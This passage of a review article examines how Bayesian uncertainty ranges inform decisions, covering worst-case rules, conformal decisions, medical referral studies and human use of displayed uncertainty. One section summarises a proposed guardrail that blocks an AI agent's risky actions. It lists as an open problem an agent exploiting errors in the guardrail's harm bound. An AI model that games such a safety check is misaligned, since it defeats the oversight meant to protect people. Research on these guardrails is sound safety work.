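where the sum runs over the outcomes y. They use one threshold for all patients and find it by trying a grid of values on held-out data. This matters because a separate CVaR for each patient, averaged afterwards, would let small losses for most patients offset huge losses for a few.

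Two settings control the rule's caution, τ for outcomes and α for the width of the credal set. The rule becomes gamma-maximin at τ = 1 and ordinary CVaR if the set shrinks to one distribution.

The action can also be a stated probability, in which case the rule produces miscalibrated probabilities by design. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is log loss and v is 0.5. The best probabilities to state are then 0.61 and 0.39. Lowering the first probability from 0.8 to 0.61 reduces the loss if the second class occurs. It carries no penalty if the first class occurs, because the loss then rises only to 0.5, which is v.

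#### Sets that barely grow

Löhr and colleagues first tested whether credal sets widen, as they should, when images are damaged. They trained networks on microscope images of blood cells and then damaged the test images in 11 ways, at five strengths. Accuracy fell considerably, but the sets from ensembles and the other existing methods grew only slightly. The sets from their own method, which counts similar training examples as evidence, grew much more. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

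They argue that ensemble members learn from the same data, so their disagreement reflects how they were trained more than how unusual the new image is. In another of their tests, networks trained on blood cells were given breast images. A credal wrapper around ten networks assigned the unfamiliar image higher uncertainty than a familiar one in only 2.5% of comparisons, far worse than guessing, while the new sets did so in 98.3%. On the usual test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the two methods were close, at 97.1% and 98.0%.

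A worst-case rule applied to the ensemble's sets would therefore be least cautious where caution is most needed. But wider sets are not necessarily right, and the new method's design almost guarantees them when an image has few close neighbours in the training data. The comparison included Bayesian networks with several priors, but not Monte Carlo dropout.

#### Medical images and a simulated emergency room

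The full method, sets and rule together, was then tested on tissue slides with the same kinds of damage. At every level of damage, its CVaR for the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of log losses was equal to or lower than that of every competitor, including two methods that train a network on its worst losses. Its mean loss was slightly higher on clean or lightly damaged slides and lower on badly damaged ones.

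The differences were smaller with the Brier score, which limits the penalty for a confident error. Löhr and colleagues also found that very wide sets push the predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes, which gives a low CVaR but a high mean loss. A low CVaR is therefore a good result only if the mean loss is also low.

A simulated triage task used explicit costs:

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
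|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

The training data included only about six septic patients with unusual symptoms, so almost everyone in the data with those symptoms was healthy. An ordinary network that minimised expected cost had a CVaR of 10.2 and a mean cost of 1.63. The new method lowered the CVaR to 6.7 and raised the mean cost to 1.97. Applying the same rule to the ensemble's sets also lowered the CVaR, but at about three times the mean cost, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care.

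With 30 unusual cases instead of six, the advantage disappeared. The ordinary network's CVaR fell to 7.4, and the rule did slightly better with the ensemble's sets (6.36) than with the new ones (6.49). The method helps most when a dangerous group is almost missing from the data, which is the situation this simulation was built to create.

#### A short road with a hidden hazard

In the driving task, a simulated car crosses a small grid. The short route takes eight steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on this route end in a crash. Its expected reward is still 20.4, compared with 14 for a safe 26-step detour. The car plans from 1,000 past observations of each ordinary cell but only one to 50 of each hazard cell.

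Löhr and colleagues compared three planners:

- The first maximised expected reward using the observed crash rates. It usually took the short route and crashed in 27% of drives.
- The second minimised CVaR using the same rates. It drove into the hazard while observations were few, because a cell with no recorded crash has an estimated crash rate of zero.
- The third minimised the worst CVaR over a range of crash rates for each cell. It never crashed, however few observations it had.

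The third planner's ranges explain the difference. The upper limit for a cell is 0.85 after one observation without a crash, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. By the time the range is narrow, enough crashes have been recorded for CVaR alone to rule out the short route.

The results were similar on a larger map, where the short route had a 13.5% chance of a crash. The second planner took the short route with up to 67 observations per hazard cell, crossed the hazard in 73% of runs with 90, and was safe with 167 or more. The third planner again never crashed.

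The method had no crashes, but every poorly observed cell on both maps was dangerous, so a planner that simply avoided unfamiliar cells would have had none either. The test does not show how much reward the method would lose on a map where most unfamiliar roads are safe. The method also needs a well-observed detour. Even with 1,000 observations per cell, the worst-case chance of a crash on the small map's detour was 4.6%, and with far fewer observations the planner might no longer choose the detour.

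### Worst cases over a set of labels

A decision-maker can also take the worst case over possible outcomes instead of possible probabilities. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, start with a conformal set of labels and choose the action whose worst outcome across those labels is least bad. If the set is "melanoma or harmless mole", leaving the lesion alone could bring a loss of 4 and treating it a loss of at most 1, so the doctor treats it. If the set is only "harmless mole", the doctor leaves it alone.

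They prove that this is the best policy for someone who knows only the set and its overall coverage, and wants the highest utility that can be guaranteed with a probability of, say, 95%. They also prove that basing decisions on sets doesn't lower this guaranteed utility, provided the sets are designed for the decision. Their algorithm therefore uses the utilities to decide which labels to include in each set. Like other conformal guarantees, this one requires exchangeable data and applies to patients only as a group.

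The guarantee covers value at risk, a cut-off that ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are. At the 20% level, leaving patient A untreated has a value at risk of zero, because 85% of such patients lose nothing, whereas the CVaR is 3. The method also needs only one probability per class, not a range, so if that probability is the average over passes, A and B get the same treatment.

In a test on chest X-rays, a policy that maximised expected utility took no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. The new method cut this to below 10% when the sets were allowed to miss the correct label 2% of the time, and average utility fell by less than 5%. For film recommendations, with a 5% miss rate, the method cut the share of bad films recommended by 75%, and average utility fell by 15%.

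The X-ray comparison depends heavily on the chosen utilities. Taking no action scores 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while further testing scores 4 and 8 respectively. If a patient must be either healthy or have COVID-19, expected utility favours testing only when the probability of COVID-19 is above 0.43. Someone concerned about the missed cases could penalise them more and keep using the average.

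### A cautious but plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a worst-case rule for blocking dangerous actions by an AI system. Before each action, a guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the bound is too high. It takes the worst case only over hypotheses that remain plausible given the data, because some absurd hypothesis always predicts disaster.

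In its simplest version, the guardrail takes its bound from the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. If melanoma is the harm and B's two possible risks are the hypotheses, the products are 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 and 0.25 × 0.45 ≈ 0.11, so the bound is 0.45. If the hypotheses were instead a risk of 0.05 with probability 0.98 and a risk of 0.95 with probability 0.02, the products would be 0.049 and 0.019. The bound would be 0.05, and the severe hypothesis would have no effect. The theorem guarantees a valid bound only after enough independent observations from an unchanging source, and does not specify how many are enough.

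A second version does not require independent data. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable under the posterior and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the hypotheses kept. In the last example, this version keeps the severe hypothesis at α = 0.01 and drops it at α = 0.05.

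The proof uses the fact that one divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis does not increase on average as data arrive. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than that product, the true hypothesis stays in the set and the bound holds at every step.

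This requires that the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero, that the posterior is exact, and that someone has defined harm. Dropout passes do not meet the second condition, because they are not draws from the exact posterior.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten actions and up to 25 moves, in which too high a reward causes an explosion. The game had 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so the second version offers a guarantee only if α is below 1/1,024. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the reverse. The experiment shows no clear practical gain over using the average at settings that let the agent act. The researchers list excessive caution as an open problem, along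 with computing the posterior and stopping an agent from exploiting errors in the estimated bound.

### Putting the cost of errors into training

Loss-calibrated inference is meant to improve the average rather than guard against the ends of the range. An approximate posterior has to be wrong somewhere, and ordinary training ignores which errors do the most harm. Simon Lacoste-Julien and colleagues illustrated this in 2011 with an engine's temperature sensor. A model used to predict failure needs to be accurate near the temperature at which the engine fails, and errors elsewhere matter little.

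Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the idea to dropout. For each training example they add a term to the usual loss,

−log Σ u(h, y) p(y | x, w)

where the sum runs over the classes y, u is the utility of choosing label h when the truth is y, and w is the set of weights under a random mask. Training alternates between choosing the h with the highest expected utility for each example and adjusting the weights.

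A simulated diabetes example converts costs into utilities by dividing the cost in pounds by 50 and subtracting the result from 2. A correct diagnosis scores 2, and calling a severe case healthy, which costs £100, scores 0. All the networks compared avoided calling sick patients healthy, but the loss-calibrated one gave fewer healthy patients a diagnosis of moderate diabetes. The common alternative, giving important classes more weight in the training loss, overfitted when some labels were wrong.

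On the CamVid road scenes, where pedestrians, cyclists and cars had higher utilities, the results were as follows.

| Training | Utility, most probable label | Utility, label with highest expected utility | Accuracy with the latter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dropout | 0.619 | 0.676 | 78.1 |
| Weighted classes | 0.633 | 0.682 | 79.6 |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.652 | 0.685 | 81.8 |

For the standard network, choosing labels by their expected loss, calculated from the average probabilities, raised the utility score by 0.057. Loss-calibrated training added only 0.009 more, but it also improved accuracy and raised the overlap between predicted and true pedestrian areas from 0.06 to 0.13.

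With the extra term, training fits the posterior multiplied by a factor that favours weights with high expected utility, so the network's range reflects the costs as well as the evidence. A hospital that changed its costs would have to retrain the network or apply a correction afterwards, the approach named in the title of *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021).

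## Have the ranges improved decisions in practice?

Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where researchers simulate referral with images that doctors have already labelled. They sort the images by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain 10%, 20% and so on, and measure accuracy on the rest. A referral curve plots this accuracy against the share removed. If uncertainty is unrelated to errors, the curve is flat, because removing images at random doesn't change the error rate.

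### Dropout on photographs of the retina

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, used Monte Carlo dropout to detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. They applied a dropout rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer and measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities across passes. The network correctly called one photograph healthy, with an average probability of disease of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14. It wrongly called another diseased, with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

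On 53,576 test photographs, the network detected retinopathy of any severity with about 87% accuracy. Referring the 20% of photographs with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%. Per 1,000 photographs, there were about 130 errors before referral and 80 among the 800 that remained, so the 200 referred photographs included about 50 errors and 150 correct classifications. Referring 200 photographs at random would have caught about 26 errors.

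Whether referral helps patients also depends on how accurately the doctors read the referred photographs, and the curve does not include their errors. If they misread 20% of the 200 difficult photographs, they add 40 errors, and the total falls only from 130 to 120. If they misread 25%, the total stays at 130.

Leibig and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. Messidor, in the table, is a separate collection of 1,200 photographs not used in training.

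| Photographs and task | AUC, none referred (%) | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, any retinopathy | 88.9 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Kaggle, moderate or worse | 92.7 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 95.6 |
| Messidor, any retinopathy | 93.6 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 96.8 |
| Messidor, more than mild | 95.5 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 |

The UK's screening service sets a minimum standard of catching 85% of eyes with sight-threatening disease and clearing 80% of the others. The networks exceeded these figures after referring 0–20% of photographs, depending on the network, the task and the dataset.

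These gains do not show that the spread itself is useful. Ranking photographs by the entropy of the average probability, which with two classes depends only on how close the average is to 0.5, worked about as well as ranking them by the standard deviation. Leibig and colleagues, who tested both, describe the entropy as a drop-in replacement. The repeated passes still helped, because the same network ranked photographs less well with dropout switched off. For detecting any retinopathy, referring up to about 30% of photographs by the entropy of its single output gave a lower AUC than referring them at random. Leibig and colleagues blame poor calibration, but temperature scaling could not have fixed this, because with two classes, dividing every score by one constant leaves the photographs in the same order of uncertainty.

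Averaging over dropout passes helps more with some diseases than others. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, it improved the diagnostic performance of three networks by 1.4% to 2.2%. The best of the three gained most on basal cell carcinoma (6.1%) and had no significant gain on melanoma.

A doctor might want to see many of the referred retinal photographs. With a cut-off of 0.2 for the standard deviation, patients with one healthy eye and one diseased eye accounted for nearly 20% of the referred photographs and about 8% of the rest, although the network had assessed each eye separately.

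The spread was less useful for finding images that did not belong in the test. Everyday photographs had higher average uncertainty than retinal ones, but the two groups overlapped, especially when the task was to detect mild disease. A second network, trained to reconstruct the first one's internal features, separated the groups much more clearly. A clinic that wants to catch unusable images may therefore need a separate detector.

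### New cameras and new patients

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, repeated the referral test with more methods and under distribution shift. They trained networks on photographs from the United States, then tested them on other American photographs and on 2,929 from India, where the patients and equipment differed. The table shows accuracy before and after referring half the photographs. The "errors caught" columns give the share of all errors that fell in the referred half, calculated from the two accuracies. Random referral would catch 50%.

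| Method | US, all (%) | US, after referral | US, errors caught | India, all (%) | India, after referral | India, errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 82 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 86 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 55 |
| Gaussian weights | 85.7 | 94.5 | 81 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 75 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3 | 97.2 | 86 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 70 |

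On American photographs, referral worked well with every method in the table, including the ordinary network. Dropout had the highest accuracy after referral, but it was also the most accurate before, and it caught only slightly more of its errors than the ordinary network did. On Indian photographs, dropout caught 55% of its errors, the same as the ordinary network and barely better than chance.

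A hospital could easily have missed this failure. Before referral, dropout's AUC was higher in India (94.0%) than in the United States (91.4%), so the network would have seemed to work well in India on the usual test. Its uncertainty was no warning either, because an Indian photograph got a higher uncertainty than an American one in only 38% of comparisons.

Band and colleagues judge the Indian results mainly by AUC, which makes them look even worse. With dropout, AUC fell to 87.4% when half the photographs were referred and to 65.3% when 70% were. They conclude that for most methods, referring photographs by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. That is slightly too harsh, because AUC can fall sharply when few diseased eyes remain. Suppose 100 healthy eyes and two diseased ones are left, and the network ranks one diseased eye above all the healthy ones and the other below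 them. The AUC is 50%, although the network has misranked only one of 102 eyes. Still, an accuracy of 88.1% instead of 86.8% is a small gain for having doctors read half the photographs.

Calibration did not predict which method's referrals would catch errors best. On Indian photographs, the network with Gaussian weights had a calibration error of 13 points, compared with 9 for dropout, yet its referrals caught far more of its errors. Using some labelled Indian photographs to choose each method's settings, without training on them, clearly improved both accuracy and referral. A hospital that adopts a network from elsewhere could do the same with a few hundred of its own labelled images.

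Dropout did better when the disease was more severe than anything in the training data. Band and colleagues trained networks on eyes with at most moderate retinopathy and tested them on 3,524 severe cases. Dropout correctly classified 86.4% of these as diseased, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network. When half the cases were referred, the figures for the rest were 99.5% for dropout, 93.2% for the ordinary network and 89.8% for an ensemble of three. However, the simulation referred half of a group that contained only severe cases. A clinic would apply one cut-off to all its patients, so it might refer far fewer of the severe ones.

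None of these tests used the spread separately. Band and colleagues ranked photographs by the entropy of the average over five passes, reasoning that data uncertainty and model uncertainty can both cause errors, so their results show how useful the average is for referral. Leibig and colleagues compared the two directly and found that the spread was no better than the average.

### Two hundred networks and one patient

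Referring patients by their average predicted probability ignores disagreement among networks that can matter for an individual patient. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The dataset covered 46,520 patients at one American hospital. The networks differed only in the random seed used in training.

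The networks performed almost equally well by the usual measures. Their AUC averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and their average calibration error was 1.6 points. Yet for some patients, the lowest and highest of the 200 probabilities were as much as 57.5 percentage points apart. Two patients with the same average risk could have quite different ranges.

Dusenberry and colleagues turned probabilities into decisions by giving each network its own threshold, chosen to flag 70% of the patients who died, with as few false alarms as possible. The 200 decisions almost all agreed for one patient they describe but were divided for another. For the second patient, a hospital using a single network would have made a decision that depended on the random seed.

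Averaging the networks' predictions removes this arbitrariness by giving everyone one stable decision. It barely improved overall performance, raising the AUC from 86.2% to 86.4%. Dusenberry and colleagues argue that doctors should still see how much the predictions differ. This information is useful, by the value-of-information argument, if the doctor can order a test or wait for more data. The study measured the differences but did not test their usefulness by having doctors respond to them.

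A smaller model produced similar ranges. It had 7.2 million parameters, while the 200 ordinary networks had 1.2 billion in total. Only its embeddings, the numbers that represent words, drugs and test results, had Gaussian distributions. In the patients' notes, rare words tended to have more uncertain embeddings than common ones, as expected if the spread reflects a lack of data.

The networks' predictions differed more for older patients and slightly more for women. Dusenberry and colleagues suggest that random variation in training could therefore harm some groups without affecting overall performance. But part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because death rates were also higher in these groups and ranges tend to widen as the average predicted probability approaches one half.

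### Stored data in recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended these methods to new fields but still mostly use stored data. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* prepared a classifier for 4MOST, an instrument that may collect 40 million spectra in its first five years. On archived spectra from an earlier survey, dropout with 100 passes was 92.6% accurate, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary network. On simulated 4MOST spectra, the figures were 93.9% and 92.8%. Calibration did not improve, and the calibration error on the archived spectra was 1.8 points for both networks.

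The gain in accuracy may come from training with dropout rather than from the passes. Dropout reduces overfitting even if users turn it off after training, and the ordinary network was trained without it. Comparing the dropout network with and without masks at prediction time would have settled this. The extra computation is manageable. One hundred passes took 0.85 milliseconds per spectrum, about 70 times as long as one ordinary prediction, so 40 million spectra would take less than ten hours on one processor.

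The paper suggests that astronomers could use the ranges to decide which objects to include in a catalogue, but it does not test this. In its examples, some galaxies without an active nucleus were confidently misclassified as having one, and a rule that kept only objects with narrow ranges would keep these errors.

Astronomers need to decide quickly which new points of light to examine before they fade. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* compared dropout and deep ensembles with a method that needs less computation and reuses two networks already trained together. Its calibration was competitive with that of the ensembles, which need much more computation. The uncertainty was concentrated along the boundary between real and false detections, where the average probability would also show doubt. The evaluation used 4,820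 archived detections from 306 objects, so it could not show whether the ranges would have helped astronomers find more supernovae.

In medicine, Xu and colleagues warn that Bayesian networks do not automatically give low uncertainty to correct predictions and high uncertainty to wrong ones. They propose a special training loss to fix this, but it too has been tested only on existing image collections. Gharoun and colleagues write that the link between better calibration and better decisions remains largely unexplored. They point out that a strict entropy cut-off can require very high confidence. With two classes, only predictions with a probability above about 0.987 pass a cut-off of 0.1 bits (they give 0.93, but that corresponds to 0.37 bits). A clinic with this cut-off might refer most of its patients.

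Engineering studies have the same limitation. Lobato and colleagues forecast the spare computing power of simulated cars, and Löhr and colleagues tested their cautious planner on small artificial maps. Live use would bring problems that are missing from stored data, such as new equipment, delays in seeing a specialist, and doctors who ignore the ranges or trust them too much.

### How people use displayed uncertainty

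In many proposed applications, a person sees the uncertainty and makes the decision. But *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that most research on uncertainty has studied AI systems in isolation. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues ran the most direct test of ranges in two online experiments, reported in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023).

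Participants read a description of a person and chose between two answers. Some judged whether a student would pass or fail a class, and others judged income or credit risk. Each participant made 40 decisions, rated their confidence after each one and then learned whether they had been right. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and it was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the task.

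The first experiment had 445 participants in three groups. One group had no help, another saw the AI's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a single probability. Seeing the prediction greatly improved accuracy. Adding the probability improved it further, but only by about a quarter as much, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The probability also made participants' confidence match their accuracy more closely. All three groups took about the same time to decide, so the gain did not come from working more slowly.

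The second experiment tested whether a range adds anything to the single probability. Marusich and colleagues ran 100 slightly altered copies of each case through the model and took the range that contained 95% of the resulting probabilities. Of the 600 participants, half saw a single probability and half saw a distribution. Some displays used a needle on a dial, which showed the distribution only as a range, and others used dots, which also showed the distribution's shape.

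Marusich and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between single probabilities and distributions (p = 0.60) or between needles and dots (p = 0.69), although they had predicted that distributions and dots would help more. They also found no significant difference in how well confidence matched accuracy.

This result fits the theory that someone who must choose at once, as these participants did, needs only the average. The experiment therefore does not show that ranges are useless to a doctor who can order another test. A better experiment would let participants buy more information and compare how well they spent their money with and without the range.

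The results may not apply directly to Bayesian networks for two other reasons. The ranges measured how sensitive one model was to small changes in its input, not uncertainty about its weights. Marusich and colleagues also used the correct answers to check the quality of the uncertainty estimates before showing them to anyone, which is impossible for new patients. They warn that less accurate estimates might not help.

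Even when shown good uncertainty estimates, few people were more accurate than the AI. In the first experiment, two of the 150 participants who saw only the prediction did better than the AI, as did seven of the 148 who also saw the probability. In the second, 5% to 7% of participants did better, depending on the display. Participants had the same information as the AI. A doctor can also examine the patient, so doctors might find more of the AI's mistakes.

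#### Reliance without better decisions

Showing people an AI's uncertainty can change how much they rely on it without making their decisions more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several experiments on this. In one, people accepted confident recommendations more often than doubtful ones, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another, cautious wording lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a third, an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed it, but its observed accuracy had more effect on whether they accepted its answers.

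If doctors find the same photographs difficult as the network does, referring those photographs to them will bring much less benefit than a simulated referral curve shows.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence an AI displayed. This is useful if the AI is well calibrated, but if it is overconfident, people may become overconfident too and be less likely to doubt its answers and notice its errors. The AI displayed its confidence as a single number, so the experiment does not show whether a wide range would protect people from this effect.

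Explaining an AI's uncertainty may have little effect on how confident people are in their decisions or how much they say they rely on the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their average confidence in their decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively. Their own ratings of how much they relied on the AI did not differ significantly either. They were only 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident when the AI was more certain.

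#### Experts and novices

There is less evidence on expertise. Marusich and colleagues recruited members of the public for tasks that need no special knowledge. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested clinicians with different amounts of experience, but the AI did not display its uncertainty. Their diagnoses were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. The clinicians tended to be more confident with the AI than without it, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.058), and their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy.

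The researchers plan to add certainty cues to the display. These cues would help if they made clinicians doubt incorrect suggestions more than correct ones. If clinicians trusted every suggestion less, they would also reject more of the correct ones. The study cannot show which would happen, or whether experienced clinicians would use a range better than trainees.

### Patients' outcomes

None of these studies followed patients to see whether displaying ranges, or using them for referral, improved their health. Such a trial may exist elsewhere, but the evidence here comes from stored data and short experiments. Studies in which doctors use AI often assess only diagnosis. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a review of AI for ear infections, describes a test in which ten trainee specialists classified 71 images. Their accuracy rose from 82.9% to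 90.0% after they saw a model's predictions, but the test did not measure treatment decisions or outcomes. The review recommends that future studies report how often a model is uncertain and check whether better agreement with a reference diagnosis also leads to unnecessary examinations or inappropriate treatment.

A trial of ranges would need to compare doctors who see only the average probability with doctors who see the average and the range, because a comparison with no AI would not show what the range adds. Both groups could order the same further tests, and the researchers would count missed disease, unnecessary tests and delays in treatment. If the range cut the share of diseased eyes that doctors missed from 10% to 9%, each group would need about 13,500 diseased eyes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of disease in the American photographs, that means screening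 about 70,000 eyes per group.
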